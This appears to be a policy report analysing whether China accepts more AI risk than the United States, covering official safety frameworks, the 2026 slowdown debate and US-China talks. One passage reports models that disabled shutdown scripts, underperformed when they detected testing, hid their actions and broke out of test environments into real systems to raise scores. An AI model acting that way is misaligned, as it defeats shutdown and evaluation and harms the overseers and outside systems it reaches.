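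They also argue that ambition makes China more willing to take risks, because it is trying to overtake the United States and challengers usually accept more risk than established powers. One of their examples of haste is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's rushed programme of collective farming and steelmaking, which led to about 30 million deaths from famine. Another is a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, when China was rushing into the commercial launch business. Finally, they expect Beijing to mishandle any AI accident, because officials risk their careers by reporting bad news. They conclude that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China".

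In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published in Joe Webster's newsletter, the China-Russia Report, Kelley said that optimism alone didn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the problem was what produced it. Drexel had heard people say that America was in its "Black Mirror" phase, after the dystopian television series, while China was still in its "Star Trek" phase. Kelley thought Americans had moved from "Star Trek" to "Black Mirror" through hard lessons, and that the Chinese media didn't teach such lessons.

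Drexel and Kelley also answer the objection that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that many of China's rules exist to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They answer a second objection, that Chinese models are less capable and so less dangerous, by arguing that Chinese companies can copy or steal stronger models and strip out the safety features.

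Most of these premises concern the danger of AI more than China's tolerance for risk. Censorship leads people to underestimate the chance of an accident. Rivalry with the United States raises the benefit of moving fast. Bad crisis management increases the harm, because an accident that officials hide does more damage. Only the claim about a loose safety culture is directly about willingness to accept risk. Kelley said that in this culture technological promise outweighs risk "pretty much every time". If that claim were wrong and all the others right, China could have more AI accidents than the United States without anybody there being more willing to accept the risk.

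Drexel and Kelley could reply that China's leaders choose to censor. If the leaders know that hiding bad news makes accidents more likely, and hide it anyway to keep the Party in control, they are accepting that risk. That would count as tolerance in the strict sense, although the benefit is political and has little to do with better AI.

### Kai-Fu Lee's "techno-utilitarian" state

Drexel and Kelley base part of their argument on Kai-Fu Lee's view that Beijing accepts risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". Lee, a Taiwan-born investor who once worked for Google, admires the Chinese approach and heads Sinovation Ventures, which funds Chinese AI companies.

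Kai-Fu Lee calls Beijing's policy "techno-utilitarian". He told Elstrom (2018), in *The race for AI supremacy*, that officials let companies try an unproven technology "in some limited way" and expand if it works, even into grey areas. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he said more bluntly that the Chinese government gets a technology into use and corrects course when problems arise, whereas Western countries want to settle questions about privacy, security and bias first. He told Project Syndicate in 2020 that the Chinese attitude was "pro-tech, pro-experimentation, and pro-speed".

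A limited trial can be the cautious choice. Suppose officials think a technology's chance of causing harm is either 2 percent or 30 percent, with even odds. Full deployment again offers a benefit of 100 and risks harm of 1,000. The average chance is 16 percent, so the expected harm is 160, and an official with a w of 1 would refuse. Suppose also that a trial at a hundredth of the scale would reveal which figure is right. The trial brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 1.6, a small net loss. The official can then deploy fully if the chance is 2 percent, for an expected net gain of 80, or stop if it is 30 percent. The trial is therefore well worth running, even for an official who would otherwise refuse full deployment.

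Testing a technology locally before expanding it nationally only works if the harm appears during the trial, officials can stop afterwards, and people on the ground report what went wrong. Publishing a model's weights fails the second condition because nobody can recall the copies. Lee disagrees with Drexel and Kelley mainly about the third. Lee assumes that the state finds out about problems and fixes them, while Drexel and Kelley think local officials hide the evidence. In that case, the national government would expand a technology based on a trial that only seemed to succeed.

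China's experience with financial technology offers some support to both sides. Lee's example is mobile payments. Alibaba launched Alipay in 2004, and regulators issued the first licences for payment services like it only in 2011. By then millions of people were using Alipay, and it became a great success. But officials also let thousands of websites match small savers with borrowers, and many of the sites were frauds or badly run. The state did correct its course, but years late. When regulators closed the last of the sites in 2020, savers were still owed hundreds of billions of yuan.

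Some of Lee's contrast between China and America is about willingness to lose money rather than physical danger. In *AI Superpowers*, as quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, he says that American politics "aggressively punishes missteps or waste in funding technological upgrades". China's idle data centres are good evidence that Beijing tolerates such waste, but a government can accept wasted subsidies and still be strict about faulty aircraft.

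The contrast also depends on who can object. Lee told McKinsey that an American truckers' union could ask the president to slow down self-driving lorries, while China would go "full speed ahead". He also told The Information that self-driving cars would probably spread in China first, because Americans would be "more caught up in the legal and moral ramifications". Chinese truckers may dislike the risk to their jobs as much as American ones do. If so, it is Chinese officials who tolerate the risk, and they don't have to listen to the truckers. Lee also has a stake in the companies he describes, which gives him a reason to present a permissive government as an advantage.

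### Newer versions of the claim

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) describes the difference as mostly one of speed and trust. Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in using AI across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. They attribute the speed partly to a political system that "tolerates far weaker protections for privacy, civil liberties, and human rights". This is a claim about w, but only for harms to privacy, civil liberties and human rights. A government that cares little about patients' privacy may still care a good deal about whether they die. Klaassen and McDonald also mention that China is short of doctors. It therefore gains more from a diagnostic system than a country with plenty of doctors does, and could accept more expected harm with the same w.

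In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026) develops Drexel and Kelley's suspicion of Chinese regulation, writing that China's AI rules are "not about safety in the Western sense" and are an instrument of political control. Developers of AI products for the public must register them and pass a security assessment before release, and the systems must reflect "socialist core values". An official safety framework from 2025 includes "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. Remler makes a good case that Beijing gives great weight to political harm, but this doesn't show that it gives little weight to accidents. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the same assessment can test for banned slogans and dangerous chemistry, though whether it does depends on the tests used.

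### Surveys of optimism

Later surveys support Drexel and Kelley's polling evidence. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, again found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Klaassen and McDonald cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The exact Chinese figures deserve some caution because Ipsos says its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and people in an authoritarian state may give a stranger the safe answer. But a 40-point gap is too large for sampling alone to explain.

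The gap is hard to interpret. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. A respondent may say yes because the benefit seems large, because harm seems unlikely or minor, or because harm matters little to them, and only the last reason shows tolerance for risk. The question also concerns everyday products, so the answers are poor evidence of what people would think about a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

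Some of the Chinese public's optimism about AI probably comes from trust in the state. Edelman's surveys regularly find that more than 80 percent of Chinese respondents trust their government, while fewer than half of Americans trust theirs. People who expect officials to keep dangerous products off the market will assume that whatever is on sale is unlikely to harm them. They may still be quite averse to risk, and would be angry to learn that officials hadn't checked the products.

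Researchers also disagree about where the optimism comes from. Drexel and Kelley attribute it to censorship. Klaassen and McDonald argue that digital payments, transport and public services visibly improved daily life for hundreds of millions of Chinese people over two decades, leading them to expect the same of the next technology. They cite polling by the UN Development Programme, which found that trust in AI was highest in low-income countries and lowest in wealthy ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries. Indonesia's press is much freer than China's, and Singapore is known for strict rules, so a country evidently doesn't need Chinese-style censorship or lax enforcement to be optimistic about AI. Censorship may still add to the optimism in China, where the state produces a steady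 stream of propaganda in AI's favour, according to Lin's *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic", 2026).

People can be optimistic about AI and also worried about it. Across the countries in the AI Index, the share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52 percent. The two 2025 shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents must have given both answers.

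In a survey that dealt more directly with catastrophic risk, students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among threats to human existence, far behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Klaassen and McDonald treat this as a sign of confidence in technology. The ranking is evidence that the students consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, at least relative to other dangers, but it can't show what they would want their government to do if they came to think the danger was real.

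### Gene editing, epidemics and cover-ups

Drexel and Kelley's main example of a careless attitude to new technology is He Jiankui, a scientist who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Drexel and Kelley say that he probably failed and may have made the children more vulnerable to other diseases. They add that he expected praise in China and at first received it, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry.

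The case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a willingness to accept risk. Chinese guidelines had ruled out implanting edited embryos since 2003, and investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval and avoided supervision. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment as soon as the news broke. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 an amendment to the criminal law made such experiments a crime. Drexel and Kelley object that newer legislation leaves loopholes. They may be right, but since He had to forge his approval, a real ethics review would probably have rejected the experiment.

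Early COVID-19 is a stronger case for them. They point to the several critical weeks between the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019 and 20 January 2020, when China acknowledged that the virus passed between people. Seven million people left the city in that time, they write. The authorities also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to spread information. Beijing had already spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat of the SARS epidemic, which officials had covered up for about four months.

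That spending is mixed evidence about the leaders' tolerance for risk. They spent money to avoid another cover-up but left in place the incentives that had caused the first, since an official who embarrassed his superiors still had more to fear than one who kept quiet. They were much less willing to allow political openness for the sake of safety than to spend money on it. The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because a free press and elections force governments to respond. Drexel and Kelley's claim that censorship makes disasters worse is well supported.

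Analysts who say that China accepts more AI risk are less convincing when they claim that it doesn't learn from disasters. Among other examples, they cite the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011, which killed 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage and censors restricted the coverage, but the government also suspended approvals for new lines, lowered top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour and published a report that blamed 54 officials. The network grew enormously over the next decade without another crash on that scale. Officially recorded deaths in coal mining fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to about 225 in 2020. Mine owners have certainly hidden some deaths, but it is hard to see how they could have hidden thousands every year from relatives and reporters.

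### Cases of caution

No single value of w fits China's response to Covid, which went from concealment to lockdowns to a sudden reopening. Three days after the period of concealment that Drexel and Kelley describe, the government locked down Wuhan. For nearly three years afterwards it tried to stamp out every outbreak. In the spring of 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, at great cost to the economy. This policy alone would suggest that China's leaders are among the most risk-averse in the world, though they heavily discounted the harm the lockdowns did. In December 2022, after protests, they dropped the policy within weeks, when many of the oldest people had not had a booster vaccination. Most outside estimates of the deaths that followed fall between one and two million.

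Chinese civil aviation shows that an industry can be secretive about its accidents and still have very few of them. Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s. After reforms, they flew from August 2010 to March 2022 without a fatal crash of a passenger airliner, while traffic grew several times over. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, months after another had crashed in Indonesia, China's regulator was the first to ground the model, two days before the American regulator. China was in a trade dispute with Washington at the time, which may have made it easier to ground an American aircraft. In March 2022, a China Eastern flight crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, investigators still had not published a full account of the cause.

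Five days after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations and ordered inspections of existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012, under stricter standards and only for sites on the coast. Nuclear power was then a national priority, as AI is now, and the government halted approvals for more than a year because of an accident in another country. Although China kept its nuclear programme and went on to build more reactors than any other country, the pause is evidence that the leadership will slow a technology it favours when it believes the danger is real.

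Drexel and Kelley looked for disasters, and a critic can just as easily look for examples of caution, so these cases are not a random sample. They do show that Chinese conduct varies greatly between industries, so an analyst who applies the record to AI has to say which industry AI resembles.

Aviation has few operators, a strong regulator, foreign partners who insist on standards, and conspicuous accidents that immediately embarrass the Party. Most deployed AI, by contrast, comes from many companies, and its harms are often scattered and slow to appear, as when a thousand patients each receive slightly worse advice. In this respect it is closer to the lending websites. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, which makes supervision easier, but a severe accident could happen before regulators had seen any smaller ones to learn from. Drexel and Kelley's pessimism therefore seems most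 justified for harms that officials can overlook or hide, and least for the spectacular catastrophes in their title.

### Low expectations of harm

China's AI developers seem to think a catastrophe is unlikely for now. Engineers and safety specialists told Lin in September 2026 that they knew about AI's existential risks. But they saw loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system, as an American problem at present, and they were much more concerned with catching up with American models. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that Chinese AI might not yet be capable enough to cause the catastrophic failures that American companies fear. Lin reports that this view is widespread in the industry.

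If Xu is right, a Chinese company that takes fewer precautions than an American one faces a smaller danger and may be no more willing to accept risk. Xu's argument gets weaker as Chinese models improve, because a model half a year behind the frontier will soon have the abilities that alarmed people in the United States half a year earlier. Developers who still give Xu's answer then will be either underestimating the harm or accepting it.

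Chinese developers may also expect others to solve the problem first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that they see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. This is a reasonable way to save money if American companies find solutions, publish them and stay ahead, but risky otherwise.

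Political leaders may hold similar beliefs for different reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every new piece of evidence into a story about AGI, while China's leaders have not come to that conclusion. The leaders do have advisers who take the danger seriously. In 2023 Drexel said that China's AI safety writers seemed "somewhat peripheral". Two years later, the Carnegie Endowment described a new official-sounding network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear, but these people are not peripheral, so Drexel and Kelley's account, in which nobody important hears about the risks, is out of date.

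### More risk than whom?

The claim that China accepts *more* risk is a comparison, and the American side of it has changed since 2023. Drexel and Kelley described a US government and a Silicon Valley many years into a backlash against the motto "move fast and break things". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes how politicians and companies in both countries use the race as a reason to drop safeguards. His American examples include a proposal in Congress to block states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in January 2026 stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly.

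Abiri's examples also weaken the idea that challengers are the ones who take risks. The United States leads in AI, and its officials cite fear of losing that lead as their reason to hurry. Fear of being overtaken can raise the perceived benefit of speed as much as the wish to overtake can.

The clearest evidence of risk tolerance would be someone stating the odds of disaster and going ahead anyway, because an outsider would then know p. American executives have come closest to doing this. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 percent while his company was building some of the most capable models in the world. Amodei expects enormous benefits and thinks others would build the technology without him, so the risk his company adds is smaller than 25 percent and his w may not be especially low. A critic who applied Drexel and Kelley's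 standard evenly would still have to ask about it. Xu gave no such figure, and an analyst who sees only that Huawei is going ahead learns very little about how much danger it would accept.

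## What Chinese leaders say about AI risk, and why they refused to slow down

No Chinese leader seems to have estimated the chance of an AI disaster, so analysts can't use official odds to work out how much danger Beijing would accept. But officials have said a lot about what could go wrong, and their warnings have become more specific since 2018. By September 2026, officials were also warning about AI that improves itself and escapes human control. That same month, Beijing dismissed an American appeal to slow AI development.

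### Xi's warnings

Xi has said little in public about AI risk, and he tends to repeat himself. At a Politburo session in October 2018, he told officials to assess and prevent the technology's potential risks and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". At another in April 2025, he called both the risks and the opportunities unprecedented and asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The summaries of the two speeches don't describe a particular disaster.

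Between those speeches, in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, said this was the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level policy document. The expert added that the passage dealt with public safety, whereas officials had previously worried mostly about online content. A month later, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition.

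Xi was more explicit in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements compiled by MIRI, a Californian institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI. MIRI had a reason to pick the most encouraging passages, but news agencies reported the speech in much the same way. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Xi as saying AI should "always remain under human control".

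Officials have since repeated his wording as a set formula. Two months later, a government committee copied his list of remedies (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) almost word for word into its guidance on AI safety. The repetition is good evidence that human control is now the agreed position, but that position does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it.

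### Three versions of the Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese account of what could go wrong with AI. A standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC, and has published a new version every September since 2024. It isn't law. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against.

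The 2024 version of the Framework says it cannot rule out that a future AI will obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, adds that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and makes "preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's principles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival.

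The Framework also covers a second catastrophic risk, that an AI model could give someone the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) identifies both risks in the Framework and notes that version 2.0 called for more consensus on a joint response to loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual concern with what people can read.

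The biggest change came in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself, with models that learn and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun what people can foresee and control. The 2024 version described loss of control only as a future possibility.

They also list things that models have reportedly done. Some disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. This closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, though the drafters name no company. They also warn that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers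 cannot repair every copy, even though most Chinese developers publish such models.

The same document makes innovation and development "the first priority" and calls for regulators to be tolerant of research. For catastrophic risk, it proposes studying guidelines that everyone could accept, so it doesn't yet contain any. A technical committee's guidance also ranks well below a State Council document. It is good evidence that the regulator and its experts take loss of control seriously, but we can infer little from it about what the Politburo would give up to prevent it.

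### One word for safety and security

English-speaking readers easily misjudge such texts because *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". The word appears in the Chinese names of the Framework, the Ministry of State Security, and cybersecurity, which is TC260's field. In official usage it also covers political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may have in mind preventing robots from injuring workers, spies from stealing data, or chatbots from spreading rumours about Party leaders.

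The Framework's list of risks "inherent" to AI includes models that deceive their testers, which an English speaker would call a safety problem. A few pages later it also includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which an English speaker would call a trade dispute. The Framework treats both as *anquan* risks.

The China Media Project warned in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of other countries. China's talk of safety can still be sincere. In a commentary on version 2.0 of the Framework, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said it was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, which Western readers would treat as three separate subjects.

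Analysts can often tell which meaning an author has in mind from the harm described and the remedy proposed. An author who proposes a filter for banned topics is protecting the regime, while one who proposes a way to interrupt a system that ignores instructions is worried about accidents. Some remedies serve both purposes, and the Party-state has no reason to choose one purpose over the other. For example, a regulator who can switch off an AI agent that attacks a power station can also switch off one that posts political satire.

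### Chen Yixin's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his essay in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September 2026. He opened by telling readers to seize the early opportunity in AI and guard against its risks, then named six. The financial news site JRJ summarises them in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

- Political security: hostile forces can mass-produce fake video, rumours and automated comments at low cost.
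- Cyberattacks: American models such as Claude Mythos make it much cheaper to find software flaws and turn them into attacks.
- Leaks and espionage: foreign spies use AI to gather data, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive information to foreign products.
- Technological monopoly: some countries use "national security" as a pretext to withhold chips and technology from others.
- Social governance: opaque algorithms, tampered data and automated decisions have outrun the law.
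- Warfare: AI is changing how armies find targets and make decisions.

Five of the six headings involve an adversary, and only the one on social governance is mainly about technology that goes wrong by itself. Loss of control is not among the headings, but the omission is not very informative because Chen runs an intelligence service and wrote about what intelligence services do. The order does matter in a text of this kind. By putting political security first, ahead of attacks on power grids and hospitals, Chen is telling officials that the Party will be least forgiving of harm to political security.

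China Daily's English report for foreign readers, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), had a different emphasis. It began with Chen's proposal for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks, and its subheading was about technology outpacing the law. Someone who read only that report might think Chen was a safety campaigner.

His concern about cyberattacks had a recent cause. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm" that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that most people in China use for messages and payments. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that AI agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's worries, but that such issues don't "go viral in public in China". If he is right, the published record understates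 Beijing's concern.

### A safety institute without a building

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment described in 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It began work in February 2025. In Chinese it is called a "research network" for "development and safety", while the English name puts safety first.

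*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says the institute's main function at the time was to represent China abroad. Its members do the technical work. Two of them, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT, a state telecoms research academy, test models for dangerous properties. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that making the institute a coalition spared the government from choosing among rival institutions, and describes its resources as limited. The institute gives foreign safety researchers someone to talk to, but it is much less useful as evidence that the state would restrain its own companies, because nothing in its described role gives it power over them.

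### September 2026

Warnings from American AI companies became much more urgent in late summer 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need the cooperation of China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

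In the essay, Amodei also asked for things that Beijing was bound to resent. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. A Chinese official would have read the essay as both an invitation to cooperate and a plan to keep China behind.

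On 13 September the state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. That same day, TC260 released its new Framework, which itself warns that AI might escape human control. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records the release at the opening of a national cybersecurity week.

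The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Guo was answering a question about one essay. He did not deny the danger or say that China would refuse to slow down on equal terms, which he was not asked about. "Refused to slow down" is a fair summary of Beijing's conduct, but it is an inference, and analysts disagree about how broadly it applies. Lian Jye Su, of the research company Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

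### Two accounts of one agreement

During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They had previously agreed on little about AI apart from a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the new agreement. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's account, and Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the Chinese one.

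| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

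The accounts differ only on the name. The White House uses "super intelligence" simply as President Trump's new word for AI. An analyst who didn't know that could wrongly take the dialogue's title as proof that Beijing now accepts that machines far beyond human ability are possible. Xinhua used the ordinary term throughout and didn't mention the supposed agreement to change it.

Neither account includes a limit on training, a definition of an incident or a way for either side to inspect the other. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Still, a government would have little use for such a channel if it thought foreigners had made up the risk of AI accidents.

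### November and after

The agreement has produced little that outsiders can see. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying "we have begun that important work". He said the two countries were still establishing the direct channel, seven weeks after agreeing to it. Neither government seems to have published any results from a November round.

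On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also said he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", though he thought one very unlikely. On 8 December a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about his remarks. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation" and improve measures to stop AI from getting out of control. She called for a global framework based on broad consensus.

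Mao did not accept a pause, reject one or mention Anthropic's own delay. She repeated Xi's July formula, and the word "fearmongering" was gone.

### Four explanations

The refusal could have several causes, and the simple model of risk tolerance helps to separate them. A government that weighs the costs and benefits of slowing down will do so if

w × d × h > c

As before, w is the weight it gives to harm and h is the size of the harm. The new terms are d, how much slowing down would reduce the chance of a disaster, and c, the losses from slowing down.

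Suppose a disaster would do harm of 1,000, and a slowdown would cut its chance from 10 percent to 6 percent at a cost of 30. A government with a w of 1 gains 40 and agrees to slow down. It would refuse if any one of four things were different:

- It tolerates catastrophic risk. With a w of 0.5, the gain is only 20.
- It doesn't believe in the catastrophe. If the chance is 1 percent to begin with, slowing down can gain at most 10.
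- It suspects that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. If the cost is 60, a gain of 40 isn't enough.
- It thinks control matters more than pace. If slowing down only cuts the chance from 10 percent to 9, the gain is 10, while inspections and the power to shut systems down might cut it to 4.

All four explanations lead to the same refusal, so outsiders cannot tell from it which one is right. But each has other consequences they can look for.

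A government with a high tolerance for catastrophic risk would admit the danger and neglect precautions, even those that would not set it back in its competition with the United States. The Framework's "first priority" for development fits this description, as do the safety network's limited resources. The incident channel fits less well, as do the May 2026 guidelines directing developers of AI agents to find ways to detect and block bad behaviour. However, these measures impose little burden, and even a very tolerant government might adopt them. High risk tolerance is the hardest explanation to rule out, but no official statement directly supports it, and the other explanations can account for the refusal to slow down without it.

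If Chinese leaders didn't believe AI would cause a catastrophe, officials would rank loss of control low and rank it higher as models improved. Officials did rank it low in late 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Huawei's Xu Zhijun doubts Chinese AI is capable enough yet to cause a catastrophe, and has suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

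Since then, it has become harder to argue that the Chinese state simply doesn't believe in the risk. Xi himself has spoken of loss of control, and TC260 now treats self-improving AI as a present concern rather than a future one. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told AFP that jumps in capability and recent incidents had made AI a higher priority for the government. Leaders may still think the danger is some years away, in which case a slowdown in 2026 would seem premature to them.

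If Beijing refuses to slow down because it suspects the United States of trying to lock in its lead, its answer should depend on the terms. The suspicion has a sound basis. If both countries stopped training today, the best Chinese models would stay about half a year behind, and if American chip controls continued during the pause, China would restart from a worse position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries that "security" may become a tool to restrict its technology. Chen includes technological monopoly among his six risks, and the Framework lists export controls as a danger. Some Western analysts share the suspicion. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories.

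The ministry's two replies are consistent with this. It was hostile in September, when asked about an essay that called for tighter chip controls, and mild in December, when asked about a pause that would bind everyone. Two press conferences are a small sample, and the summit in between may have improved the tone. But Beijing also had more cause for suspicion by December, because the American rule of 19 November on overseas data centres did much of what Amodei had asked for in September.

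Channing Lee describes the fourth possibility in "Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?", a newsletter published on 29 September 2026 by SCSP, an American technology and national security think tank. In Lee's account, the Chinese debate is about control more than speed. A government with this view would require developers to monitor their systems and be able to stop them, but would see little point in a general pause. This fits Xi's formula well, and it also fits the party's broader preference for supervision. Tse says that Beijing thinks of AI as "closer to electricity or the automobile", which a state makes safe with standards and inspections. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise finds that policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

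Lee's account explains what Beijing offers in place of a slowdown better than the other three do, but it doesn't explain why both Xi and TC260 have publicly expressed concern about speed. Control also takes time, because testers need months to find out how a new model behaves. If models improve every few weeks, a regulator who wants to understand them before release will have to slow developers down. Chinese officials have not said what they would do in that case.

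Most likely, Beijing believes the danger is real but not yet close, trusts supervision to contain it, and would reject a pause designed in America in any case. Even a fairly cautious government with these views would refuse to slow down.

The American government also refused to slow down. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Asked about a coordinated slowdown, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Analysts who take Beijing's refusal as proof of an unusual appetite for risk would have to say the same of Washington, which had heard the warnings from its own companies. Each government can point to the other as its reason for refusing. Beijing's answer to a formal American offer of an equal, verifiable pause with some relief from chip controls would distinguish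 between the explanations for its refusal. By early December, Washington had made no such offer. Only the head of a company had proposed a pause, and without the relief from chip controls.

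## What Chinese rules and deployments show

Beijing's reasons for refusing a slowdown are uncertain, but its public rules show which harms it will delay a product to prevent. China checks public chatbots more thoroughly before release than the United States does. But it has only guidance on the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, while California has a binding law.

### Before a chatbot reaches the public

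A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The main rules are the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for people in China, even if the provider is abroad. But Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, explain that the rules exclude companies and institutes that develop or use such models without offering them to the public. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it in-house without any duty under these rules.

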